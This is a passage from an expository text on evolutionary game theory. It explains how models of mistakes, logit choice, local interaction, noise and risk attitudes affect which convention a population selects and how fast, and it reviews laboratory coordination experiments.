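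Bergin and Lipman objected that nobody had a model of why mistakes happen, and that without one there is no reason to prefer equal rates to any others. They didn't conclude that the selection theorems were useless. Mistake rates might also change over time. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, let them decline to zero as play goes on. If the starting point still loses its influence, the population ends up at the usual long-run equilibrium, but the conditions for this become more restrictive as the population grows.

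### Mistakes that take effort to avoid

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supplied a model of the missing kind. Each player chooses a mistake probability ε and pays δv(ε) for the effort of keeping it that low. Each further reduction is harder than the last, and avoiding mistakes completely is infinitely costly. If a mistake loses L on average, the player takes care up to the point where

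−v′(ε) = L/δ.

One of their examples is v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which gives ε = δ/(δ + L). A hunter who deviates loses L = 1 at all-stag and L = 3 at all-hare. As avoiding mistakes takes less effort (δ goes to zero), both mistake rates vanish, but mistakes remain about three times as common at all-stag. Hare is still selected because the rates differ only by a constant multiple. In any symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a deviation loses more, so its basin is larger and players inside it are also more careful.

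This effect is the opposite of the one in the story about contented hunters. Hunters at all-stag earn the most, so they have the least reason to experiment, but they also lose the least from a slip, so they have the least reason to be careful. Kolstad (2005), in *Evolution With Endogenous Mutations*, argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from the assumption that players look at payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not from the cost of effort. If hunters instead took more care the more they earned, they would make fewer mistakes at all-stag than at all-hare.

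The argument is weaker when the players have different roles. Suppose two populations must coordinate on one of two conventions. The first convention pays 2 to the first population and 1 to the second, and the second convention reverses these payoffs. If only the second population makes mistakes, they must make up two thirds of a sample to upset the first convention, but only one third to upset the second. Rare mistakes therefore favor the first convention, which is the one preferred by the population that makes no mistakes.

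Even if both roles find it equally hard to avoid mistakes, the risk-dominant convention may not be selected. In another of van Damme and Weibull's games, convention A gives the row player 5 and the column player 1, and B gives each of them 2. A is risk dominant, since 5 × 1 exceeds 2 × 2. But the column player loses only 1 by deviating from A, and every other deviation from a convention loses at least 2. Suppose a mistake that loses 1 has probability ε, one that loses 2 has probability ε³, and one that loses 5 is no more likely than that. The most likely way to leave A is then for 5/7 of a sample of column players to make mistakes of probability ε, while the most likely way to leave B is for 2/7 of the sample to make mistakes of probability ε³. In a sample of size n, the probabilities are on the order of ε^(5n/7) for leaving A and ε^(6n/7) for leaving B, so B is selected when ε is small.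 Van Damme and Weibull rule out such cases with conditions on v that keep all the mistake rates within a constant multiple of one another.

### The logit rule and potential games

*Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) applies the same method and arrives at rules similar to the logit rule, under which costly mistakes are rarer by whole orders of magnitude. A player who reconsiders chooses action a with probability

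exp(u(a)/η) / (sum of exp(u(b)/η) over all actions b),

where u(a) is what a would earn against current play and η is the amount of noise. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces this kind of random choice back to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927. Game theorists also call it log-linear learning, because the logarithm of the odds between two actions is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. As η falls to zero, the player almost always makes the best reply. An action that earns d less than the best one has a probability of order exp(−d/η), so it adds d to a transition cost where an ordinary mistake adds 1.

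With η at 0.5, a hunter strays from all-stag 12 per cent of the time and from all-hare 0.25 per cent of the time. The ratio between these rates grows without limit as the noise falls, so the point about constant multiples doesn't apply, and we have to work out again which convention learning selects.

This is easy in a potential game. A potential is a function P of everyone's actions. When one player switches alone, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For two stag hunters, let P be 0 when both hunt hare. If one switches to stag, that hunter's payoff falls from 3 to 0, so P falls to −3. If the other then switches too, their payoff rises from 3 to 4, so P rises to −2. The potential is highest when both hunt hare.

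Suppose players reconsider one at a time in random order, and let x and y be two combinations of actions that differ only in what one player does. The logit probabilities of moving from x to y and back have the same denominator, so their ratio is exp((P(y) − P(x))/η). Now let the population spend its time so that

μ(x) is proportional to exp(P(x)/η).

Moves from x to y are then as frequent as moves from y to x. Since this is true of every such pair, the shares of time don't change, and μ is the stationary distribution. The formula holds at any level of noise and doesn't require trees. As η goes to zero, the share of time spent in the combinations with the highest potential approaches one.

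*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) shows that every symmetric two-action game has a potential, including games played in a large population. If each of the ten hunters earns the average payoff against the other nine, the first to switch from all-hare loses 3, the second loses 2.56, and the losses shrink until the seventh loses 0.33. The last three gain by switching. The losses add up to 11.67 and the gains to 1.67, so the potential is 10 lower at all-stag than at all-hare. With η at 1, the population spends about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as long at all-hare as at all-stag.

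### Equilibria that win under many rules

We can ask which equilibria are selected under every reasonable model of mistakes, instead of defending one model. Blume considered rules in which the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their payoffs. He called such a rule skew-symmetric if swapping the names of the actions changes nothing. In large populations that play a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, every skew-symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. For any rule in his class that isn't skew-symmetric, there is some coordination game in which it selects the equilibrium that isn't risk-dominant.

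Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, extended the question to two-action games with any payoffs, including games such as traffic congestion, where an action's payoff need not change linearly with the number of people who use it. In his family of rules, c(d) measures how unlikely a player is to make a mistake that loses d, and it never falls as d rises. When all mistakes are equally likely, c(d) = 1. The logit rule has c(d) = d. The probit rule, in which normally distributed noise blurs the payoffs players see, has c(d) = d²/4.

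These rules can select different actions. In one of Sandholm's examples, the first action is better by 1 when fewer than two thirds of the population use the second, and the second is better by k otherwise. Equal mistakes always select the first action, because its basin is wider and only width matters under that rule. The logit rule also takes into account how much better each action is, and it selects the second action if k is above 2. The probit rule gives large differences still more weight and selects the second action if k is above √2, or about 1.41.

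Sandholm calls an action stochastically dominant if, for every amount a from zero upwards, the range of population shares where it leads its rival by more than a is at least as wide as the range where its rival leads by more than a. He proved that an action is stochastically stable under every rule in the family exactly when it is stochastically dominant (apart from some subtleties about ties). In the stag hunt, hare is stochastically dominant. Its lead shrinks in a straight line from 3 when nobody hunts stag to zero when 75 per cent do, and stag's lead then grows to 1. For example, hare leads by more than half a point over 62.5 per cent of the range, and stag does over 12.5 per cent. Whenever payoffs come from random pairing in a two-by-two coordination game, the lead changes in a straight line and the risk-dominant action is also stochastically dominant.

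Sandholm also found that, for these rules, the result is the same whether the noise vanishes first or the population grows first. The order can matter if players imitate one another and occasionally make mistakes.

So Bergin and Lipman's reversal requires hunters to make the mistake that loses 1 far less often than the mistake that loses 3. This is odd if mistakes come from carelessness, but less odd if hunters at all-hare deliberately try stag in the hope that others will follow. Experiments are needed to tell whether people's deviations look more like slips or more like these deliberate attempts.

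### Populations that follow different rules

Real populations probably don't follow a single rule. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, gives a test for each person's rule. Compare any state with any second state in which everyone who played B in the first plays A. A person's rule favours A if, in order of magnitude, they are never more likely to switch to B in the first state than to A in the second. Marcin Peski had already proved that if the population as a whole has this property, the state where everyone plays A is stochastically stable. Newton proved that the population has it whenever each person's rule does. His result allows people to follow different rules, alternate between several, and revise together or separately.

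For people who consider only their own gains and losses, the rule favours A if A is risk dominant. For two common kinds of imitator, those who copy the most successful player and those who switch when they are doing badly, Newton's condition is that A pays at least as much as B both when players match and when they don't. The better computer system in the dormitory meets both conditions, so it remains stochastically stable in any mixture of these types. In the stag hunt, hare is risk dominant, but neither action meets the condition for imitators, since stag pays more when players match and hare pays more when they don't. Van Damme and Weibull cite a model of imitation by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which the population reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium even if the other one is risk dominant.

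Newton's framework also covers people who care about others. If each hunter values the partner's payoff as much as their own, each gets 8 when both hunt stag, 6 when both hunt hare, and 3 when they choose differently. A hunter who deviates alone now loses 5 when both were hunting stag and 3 when both were hunting hare. Stag is therefore risk dominant, and both equally likely mistakes and the logit rule select it in a large population.

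### Learners who seek or avoid risk

Attitudes to risk can also reverse the outcome without any change in the mistakes. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, a player values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average. Positive β gives more weight to good outcomes and negative β to bad ones, while β = 0 gives the ordinary average. An even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 2 to a neutral player, about 3.3 at β = 1 and about 0.7 at β = −1.

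In the stag hunt, this moves the share of stag hunters above which stag is the better choice from 3/4 to

(e^{3β} − 1) / (e^{4β} − 1).

The threshold is about 36 per cent at β = 1 and 97 per cent at β = −1. It reaches one half at β = 0.61, and above that value equal mistakes select stag in a large population. The logit rule selects stag only when β is above about 0.90. Between 0.61 and about 0.90, the outcome depends on the kind of mistake, even though this is a symmetric two-by-two game. The players' valuations no longer change linearly with the share of stag hunters, so Sandholm's guarantee for random pairing no longer applies.

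An equilibrium that is both payoff dominant and better in the worst case (with ties allowed in one of the two) is selected in large populations, whatever the attitude to risk and under both rules. The better computer system again meets this condition. With two populations, the result depends on the balance between their attitudes to risk. The same paper simulates a game in which the first population can take a safe 4 or try for 7 and risk getting 1. The second population does slightly better if the first plays safe. The more risk-seeking the first population was, the more often the runs ended at the equilibrium that gave it 7.

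### More than two actions

Sandholm's and Blume's guarantees cover games with two actions. Much can change with a third. In the three-action game of the previous section, equally likely mistakes select B because it takes only a few mistaken plays of A to move play away from C.

The logit rule makes that exit unlikely, because the first player to stray from C to A loses 8, while one who strays to B loses only 3. This game has no potential, so we need the trees again, adding up the losses per head in a large population. On the way from C to B, the loss from switching falls steadily from 3 to zero as the first 60 per cent switch, for a total of 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Going by way of A would bring the total to about 2.0. From B to C, the loss starts at 2 and reaches zero at 40 per cent, for a total of 0.4, and the total from A to B is about 0.06. The smallest total is therefore 0.96 for a tree pointing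 to B and 0.46 for one pointing to C, so the logit rule selects C, whereas equal mistakes select B.

Players' attitudes to risk matter just as much in this game. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* proves that, when all mistakes are equally likely, sufficiently risk-seeking players in a large enough population select the payoff-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric coordination game with any number of actions. In this game they select C, while strongly risk-averse players stay with B, which never pays less than 5. To predict the long-run outcome of such a game, we would need to know the players' payoffs, how they make mistakes, and how they feel about risk.

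## How long selection takes

We can calculate the share of time a population spends at each convention in the long run without knowing how long it takes to leave the wrong one. If each person errs with probability ε, a move that needs m mistakes in the same period has a probability of order ε^m, so the expected wait is of order 1/ε^m periods. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper, but they also lengthen this wait. For example, ten students who all use the worse computer system need four simultaneous mistakes to switch to the better one. That happens about once in 78 periods if each student errs 10 per cent of the time, and about once in 500,000 if each errs 1 per cent of the time.

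A larger population delays it too. Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated the average waits for a mistake rate of 10 per cent, with the better system worth twice as much as the other:

| Students | Mistakes to leave the worse convention | Periods spent there | Mistakes to leave the better convention | Periods spent there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 | 14 | 4.6 billion |

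The same calculation for 100 students gives about 14 billion periods at the worse convention. If students reconsider twice a year, ten of them would be stuck there for 39 years on average, and twenty for 210 years. The theorem is still true for a hundred students, but it is no use to them because they would be stuck for longer than the Earth has existed.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob themselves conceded that selection can be slow. Weidenholzer (2010) recounts in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that their example was the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has so many users that independent mistakes are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in a large population whose members are all equally likely to meet.

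### Neighbours on a ring

Ellison also found that the wait can be much shorter if people meet only a few neighbours. Suppose the stag hunters live around a lake and each hunts equally often with the neighbour on the left and the neighbour on the right. A hunter with one neighbour of each kind does better with hare, since hare is risk dominant. If everyone hunts stag, a single slip can then spread:

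1. One hunter goes for hare by mistake. Both neighbours now do better with hare.
2. If one of them reconsiders before the first hunter does, two hare hunters live side by side. Each has a neighbour who hunts hare, so neither goes back to stag.
3. The hunters at either end of the pair now have a hare hunter next door, so they switch as well. The group keeps growing at both ends until it closes the ring.

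Stag can't spread this way, because a hare hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour still prefers hare. As long as any two adjacent hunters hunt hare, hare will take over again. With 100 hunters, it therefore takes one mistake to leave all-stag and at least 50 to leave all-hare. If all 100 met one another, it would take 25 mistakes to leave all-stag and 76 to leave all-hare.

In the general version, each player has k neighbours on each side. A risk-dominant action spreads from a group of k adjacent players, so the expected wait is of order 1/ε^k for a ring of any size. Weidenholzer shows that the risk-dominant action is the only stochastically stable one if the ring has more than (k + 1)² players. On a large ring, slips start new groups in many places at once, so the time to convert most players doesn't grow with the size of the ring either.

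The ring also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection about unequal mistake rates. When everyone met everyone, a mistake rate of ε³ in stag's basin and ε elsewhere was enough to select stag. On the ring, a single mistake, with probability of order ε³, can still end all-stag. With eight hunters, leaving all-hare takes at least four mistakes, each with probability of order ε, so hare is selected. A larger ring increases hare's advantage. Weidenholzer credits the general argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

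Selection can be much slower on other networks. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found slow convergence on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast convergence where links are mostly local. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest through well-connected populations. One infected contact can be enough to catch a disease, but people adopt a convention only if enough of their contacts already follow it. A small group of adopters can support one another only if they have few links to outsiders.

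### Change in small steps

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, showed that selection is also faster when a population can pause between small changes. In his example, a mouse evolves into a bat through two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. Suppose each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance per generation. If an animal with only the flap can't survive, both mutations must happen together, which takes about a trillion generations. If it can survive, the mutations can happen one after the other, each taking about a million generations.

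Ellison turned this into a test that often removes the need to compare trees. The *radius* of a convention is the fewest mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The *coradius* is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the starting point that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one. For the better system in the dormitory of ten, the radius is 7 and the coradius is 4.

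To find the *modified coradius*, we take the number of mutations a path needs and subtract the radius of each convention where the path pauses on the way. The bat needs 1 + 1 mutations, less 1 for the pause, so its modified coradius is 1. Ellison proved that the test also works with this smaller number, and that the expected wait to reach the selected convention is at most of order (1/ε) to the power of the modified coradius. Switching costs can speed up selection for the same reason. People who are nearly indifferent stay where a mistake has put them, which gives others time to make mistakes too.

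Intermediate steps and local interaction can together change which convention is selected. In the three-action game with conventions A, B and C, equally likely mistakes select B if everyone meets everyone. Suppose instead that the players are on a ring with two neighbours each. A player with one B neighbour and one C neighbour earns 6 from B and 6.5 from C, so a single mistake can start the spread of C through a ring of B players. A player with one A neighbour and one B neighbour does best with B, so a single mistake also leads from A to B. The path from A through B to C therefore takes two mistakes, and subtracting B's radius of 1 gives C a modified coradius of 1.

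A single mistake can't dislodge C. If someone plays A by mistake, both neighbours may switch to B, but the players beyond them have one B neighbour and one C neighbour, so they stay with C. C then spreads back inwards. The radius of C is therefore at least 2, and the ring selects C. As Weidenholzer notes, the two ways of meeting can lead to different conventions when a game has three actions, none of which is globally risk dominant.

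### More noise and smaller samples

The theorems let the mistake rate go to zero because this makes the calculation tractable. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, asked what happens at moderate noise when everyone meets everyone. Matching on an old system pays 1 and matching on a new one pays 1 + α. Everyone starts with the old system and revises by the logit rule. If a share x has adopted the new system, a person who reconsiders chooses it with probability

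f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − (2 + α)x))),

where a higher β means less noise. In a large population, the share of adopters rises as long as f(x) is greater than x.

Suppose the new system is twice as good and people choose it 5 per cent of the time when nobody else has it. When 10 per cent have adopted it, 11 per cent of those who reconsider choose it, and at 20 per cent adoption, 24 per cent do, so adoption never stalls. Kreindler and Young's equation gives about 13 revisions per person to reach a majority and about 17 to reach 99 per cent. As more people adopt the new system by mistake, the next person loses less by choosing it, and under the logit rule people make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. If people always erred 5 per cent of the time, adoption would hover around 5 per cent until chance pushed it past a third.

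If the initial error rate is 2 per cent instead, adoption stalls just below 3 per cent. Getting further takes luck, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the population. Kreindler and Young proved that there is a sharp threshold between the two cases. With an initial error rate above about 12 per cent, selection is fast for any positive α. Below that rate, it is fast if

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

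At 5 per cent, a payoff 81 per cent higher than the old system's is enough, and at 2 per cent, a payoff about four times as high is enough. The same equations describe people who make no mistakes but have fixed differences in taste, so variety in a population can have the same effect as noise.

Noise high enough to make selection fast also leaves it incomplete. With an initial error rate of 12 per cent, a system that is 10 per cent better than its rival ends up with only about 79 per cent of the population.

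Small samples can speed up selection with hardly any mistakes. Kreindler and Young describe earlier work by Sandholm in which players respond to a few others drawn at random. In the stag hunt, a hunter who looks at two others hunts hare if at least one of them does. If a share x hunts hare, the chance of seeing at least one hare hunter is 1 − (1 − x)², which is nearly 2x when x is small. If everyone revises in every round, the share hunting hare rises from 1 per cent to 92 per cent in eight rounds. Someone still has to try hare first, because no sample includes a hare hunter when everyone hunts stag.

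### Arriving quickly and leaving slowly

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, found a general way to prove such results. They call convergence to a set of states fast if the population reaches the set quickly and leaves it slowly. It reaches the set quickly if the expected wait from every starting point stays below a fixed bound as the population grows. It leaves slowly if the chance of straying any given distance from the set within any fixed time goes to zero as the population grows.

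We can prove that a population arrives quickly by finding a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far each state is from the target set. If V falls by at least c per period on average everywhere outside the set, a population that starts at V = v needs at most about v/c periods on average to reach it. For the system that is twice as good, with an initial error rate of 5 per cent, let V be the gap between its share of users and one half. The share grows most slowly at around 12 per cent adoption, where it gains 1.2 percentage points per period. Closing the 50-point gap therefore takes at most 50/1.2, or about 42 periods. The true figure is 13, but we found this bound without solving the equation.

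A similar condition implies that the population leaves slowly. If V falls on average outside the set and no single step is large, the population must take many steps against the drift to get away, which becomes less likely as the population grows.

Finding a suitable V can be difficult. On a ring, the number of people who play the risk-dominant action doesn't work as V, because mistakes slightly reduce it when those people already form one solid block covering more than half of the ring. The number of people for whom that action is the best reply still rises in this case, but it does not change in some scattered patterns. Ellison and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of the two numbers works.

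They also applied the method to a ring on which each player responds to two neighbours and two people drawn at random, and adopts the risk-dominant action if at least two of the four use it. Without mistakes, small groups of adopters tend to shrink from the edges, so the action does not spread from them as it does on Ellison's ring. With a mistake rate ε above 6.5 per cent, the population still converges fast to states in which more than 1 − 1.5ε of the players use the risk-dominant action. At a mistake rate of 7 per cent, that share is about 90 per cent.

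### Payoffs that change

So far the payoffs have been fixed and the players short-sighted. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, changed both assumptions and showed how an equilibrium can be selected without relying on mistakes. In a stag hunt version of their model, the value of a hare, v, drifts up and down at random while a share in a stag stays at 4. The hunters see the current value and look ahead, but each can switch prey only occasionally, and they get these chances at different times. Hunting hare is better whatever the others do if v rises far enough above 4, and hunting stag is better whatever they do if v falls far enough below zero.

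Suppose a hunter gets a chance to choose when v is just below the level at which hare becomes best whatever the others do. Before the hunter's next chance, v may cross that level, and others who choose then will go for hare. This makes hare the better choice at the slightly lower value too. Since every hunter can work this out, the same reasoning applies a little further down, and so on. Similar reasoning for stag starts at the lowest values of v and works upwards. If chances to revise come often enough, the two lines of reasoning meet at v = 2, where risk dominance passes from stag to hare. Every hunter then switches at the first opportunity, to hare if v is above 2, even if everybody else is still hunting stag, and to stag if v is below 2.

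This argument requires that only a few hunters revise their choices at any moment. If many chose at the same value of v, they could coordinate on either action, and there might again be several equilibria.

History matters again if chances to revise remain infrequent, v drifts very slowly and the hunters are impatient. Let λ be the rate at which chances to revise arrive, r the rate at which hunters discount the future, and x the share who hunt stag. Hunters then choose as if an opponent hunted stag with probability

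(λ + rx) / (2λ + r).

For perfectly patient hunters, r is zero and the probability is 1/2. If r equals λ, the probability is 2/3 when everyone hunts stag and 1/3 when nobody does. Stag hunters then stay with stag until a hare is worth more than 2.67, and hare hunters stay with hare until it is worth less than 1.33. Between those values, what the population does next depends on what it was doing at the start.

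### When the starting point is the better guide

The starting point predicts behaviour better than the selection theorems do when the period we care about is short compared with the expected wait to leave the first convention. That wait can exceed any practical horizon in a large population where everyone meets everyone, samples are large, and mistakes are rare and equally likely. The theorems of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young then describe what Burdzy and colleagues call the "ultra-long run", so the starting point better predicts anything we could observe. With a few neighbours, small samples or enough noise, risk dominance can be the better guide within tens of rounds. With drifting payoffs and frequent chances to revise, players reach the risk-dominant equilibrium after only one revision each.

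Sometimes neither is a good guide, because the population takes too long to reach any equilibrium. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) describes a game with three roles, each with its own population, and eight strategies in total. From every state, some series of improving moves leads to an equilibrium. Players switch strategies when the gain exceeds a random cost. If these costs are independent, the time needed to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population. If shocks sometimes hold back everyone who uses a particular strategy, the time stays bounded, however large the population. A shock that stops one group lets another move first, so the population can follow a path to equilibrium that it would probably miss if all the groups kept moving at once.

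## Evidence from people: laboratory games and customary contracts

Experimenters can check how groups start, whether people choose the best reply to what others have just done, and what their mistakes look like. They can also see which convention a group reaches after ten or two hundred rounds, but no experiment can run long enough to test a theorem about the long run.

### Large groups and pairs

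Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, extended the stag hunt to more players and more actions. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort in the group, and each player earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort) − 0.10 × (own effort).

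Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. If everyone else chooses the same effort, a player loses 10 cents for each step above or below it. A step up wastes 10 cents of effort, while a step down saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents by lowering the minimum. The game therefore has seven strict equilibria, one for each effort, and each is better for everyone than the one below it.

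Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, reports that effort drifted down towards the worst equilibrium in all nine trials with large groups. In the first round, 31 per cent of people had chosen the highest effort, 7, and only 2 per cent the lowest, 1. The experimenters also had people play in pairs, with a new partner each round and the lower of the two efforts setting their pay. In both of these trials, efforts converged very slowly, showed no clear trend and stayed moderately inefficient.

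In 1991 the same team ran games in which pay depended on the median effort of nine players instead of the lowest. In all 12 trials, the group converged almost perfectly on its first-round median, even though that median differed between groups and was usually inefficient. Crawford compares these games to a faculty meeting that can't start without a quorum. If everyone has to be there, one latecomer delays the meeting and people learn to come late, whereas a few latecomers make no difference if half is enough.

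A 1993 experiment had 18 people bid in each round for nine places in a median game. Without an auction, all six groups had settled at inefficient equilibria. With one, all eight groups bid the price so high that players could recover it only at the best equilibrium, and they reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. The price was a sunk cost by the time play started, so it didn't change anyone's best reply. But players could infer from it that the others expected high effort, since nobody would pay so much otherwise.

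### Why groups lock in

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, works out which equilibria rare mistakes would select in these games. If pay depends on the lowest effort, or on any rank below the median, only the lowest-effort equilibrium is stochastically stable. If it depends on the median, all seven equilibria are. This roughly fits the results, since the large groups fell to the lowest effort and the median groups ended up at various levels. However, persistent mistakes should keep a median group moving among the seven levels indefinitely, and the real median groups stayed where they began.

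Crawford's explanation is that the mistakes die out. In a simplified form of the model, each player starts with a guess and then adjusts it after every announcement:

new effort = β × (announced effort) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + shock,

where β is above zero and at most 1. The shock represents differences in how people interpret the same history. It gets smaller as they learn to predict one another.

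If there are no shocks after the first round, everyone moves towards the announced effort and nobody goes past it. The announced minimum or median therefore never changes, and the group converges on the first announcement. This describes the groups whose pay depended on the median effort well, but not the large groups whose pay depended on the lowest effort. In those large groups, the minimum fell on 9 of the 13 occasions when it still could, which requires somebody to go below the last announcement.

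Group size matters because a single low choice sets the minimum. If individual choices are normally distributed, the lowest of 15 is typically about 1.7 standard deviations below the average, while the median of nine is typically at the average. The same individual uncertainty therefore pulls choices down in the large groups but not in the median groups.

Random pairs behave more like the median groups. Raising effort by one step costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if the partner's effort is higher, so it pays on average only if more than half of the population choose a higher effort. The best choice is therefore the population's median effort, and the shocks push effort neither up nor down.

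Crawford proves that such a group locks in on one equilibrium if the sum of the shocks' variances over time is finite, as it is when the variance after t rounds is proportional to 1/t². If the variance levels off above zero, the group never locks in. In Crawford's estimates from the experiments, the variance declines steadily towards zero. Which equilibrium a group reaches then depends on how far the early shocks move it before they fade, so the best possible prediction is a probability for each equilibrium.

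Crawford adds that lasting randomness needs a source, such as fresh uncertainty in every period or a steady flow of newcomers. The selection theorems should therefore apply better to a dormitory that takes in new residents every year than to a fixed group whose members learn one another's habits.

But a group may repeat its first outcome for reasons other than its history. Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that cautious people may choose the safe action in the first round and keep choosing it because they are still cautious. To tell whether history or caution explains the repetition, an experimenter would have to give similar groups different histories.

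### Stag hunts that differ in the cost of a wrong choice

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three two-player games with these payoffs:

| Game | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

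In all three games, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 80 per cent. The basins of attraction are therefore the same, and so is the number of mistakes it takes to leave each convention. The games differ in how much a wrong choice reduces a player's payoff. Against a partner who hunts hare, hunting stag earns 40 less than hunting hare in the first game, 20 less in the second and 12 less in the third. People moved towards hare more strongly in the games where a wrong choice reduced their payoff more, whereas they should have behaved alike in all three if only the number of mistakes mattered.

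Hare is also a steadier choice in the first game. Its payoff varies by only 5, compared with 20 in the second game and 30 in the third, while stag's varies by 45 in all three. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports a follow-up experiment. Raising the loss from a wrong choice had no effect on what people chose when the ratio of hare's range to stag's was held constant. Lowering that ratio without changing the loss sharply increased the share who played the risk-dominant action. People seem to have been responding to the spread of payoffs, which is not part of the standard definition of risk dominance.

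People don't always settle on the safer equilibrium either. In the experiment in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other one was risk dominant. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by adapting to one another, and the shape of the network made no difference to their chance of reaching the better one. In Ellison's ring, one slip can spread the risk-dominant action to everybody, so we would expect the network's shape to matter. Players' reactions to deviations also gave the experimenters reason to doubt that noise favours risk dominance.

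### What people's mistakes look like

In simple coordination games, people usually choose the best reply to recent play, as the selection theorems assume. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96 per cent of decisions in their network experiment were best replies to the current situation. In Lim and Neary (2016), *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, the figure was about 92 per cent.

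Lim and Neary designed their game to find out what the remaining choices look like. They ran 12 sessions, each with 20 people who played for 200 rounds. Everyone chose between two actions, a and b, and earned more when more of the others chose the same action. Members of group A preferred to coordinate on a, and members of group B preferred b. In the first game, for example, an A player earned 0.57 if everybody chose a and 0.43 if everybody chose b, while a B player earned 0.33 and 0.67. Each group playing its own favourite was also an equilibrium. After each round, players learned how many people had chosen each action, but not which groups those people belonged to.

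The populations kept leaving equilibria, crossing from one basin of attraction to another at least 5 times in every session and 27 times in the most volatile one. Deviations became rarer over the 200 rounds, as in Crawford's account, but they didn't stop soon enough for the populations to lock in early.

The deviations also had a clear direction. This table shows how often each group departed from its best reply, in per cent:

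| Game | A players, best reply a | B players, best reply a | A players, best reply b | B players, best reply b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (11 A, 9 B) | 2.3 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 (12 A, 8 B) | 1.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 (15 A, 5 B) | 6.5 | 34.8 | 12.6 | 1.5 |

In every comparison, people deviated more often when the best reply was the action they liked less. The 79 per cent comes from a game that settled on the other action, so it is probably based on few observations. Deviations also came in runs. Players deviated about half the time if they had done so in the previous round, and 3 or 4 per cent of the time if they had not. In a questionnaire afterwards, some players said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state.

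Mäs and Nax also found that people deviated less often when the best reply was the option they preferred, but found little sign that deviations cluster in time. Their players didn't know one another's payoffs or the structure of the network, so they may have had less reason to keep deviating in the hope that others would follow.

The evidence is more divided on whether people deviate less often when deviating would lose them more. Mäs and Nax found that they do, as the logit rule requires. Lim and Neary tested two implications of the rule, that people deviate less when the best reply pays more and that they deviate more when the alternative pays more. The two did not hold together in any of the 12 sessions. Over all the data, deviations were rarer when the best reply paid well, but the payoff from deviating made no clear difference. This pattern, which is strong only in the third game, resembles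 Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that people experiment less when they are already doing well.

Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018), combined the two ideas in a logit rule with a bias towards deviations that would help one's own group. Their experiments suggested that deviations depend on payoffs and show this bias. All three studies found that people aim their deviations, and two found that people deviate less often when doing so sacrifices more payoff, as the logit rule implies. People in these experiments sometimes slip, but a large share of the deviations treated as mistakes in the theorems looks deliberate.

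Surprisingly, then, assuming that everyone is equally likely to err correctly predicts where Lim and Neary's populations ended up. They eventually converged on b in the first game and on a in the other two, which are the stochastically stable conventions under that assumption. The logit rule gets the third game wrong, and a rule under which people deviate only towards their own group's favourite predicts b in all three. With three games and 200 rounds, the correct predictions may well be luck. Still, we can't infer which rule best predicts a population's convention directly from which rule best describes its members' mistakes.

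### How risky is it to cooperate?

Experimenters have also studied when people reach a cooperative equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments in a 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In a typical experiment, a random draw after each round determines whether the pair plays another, so the chance of continuing serves as the discount factor δ.

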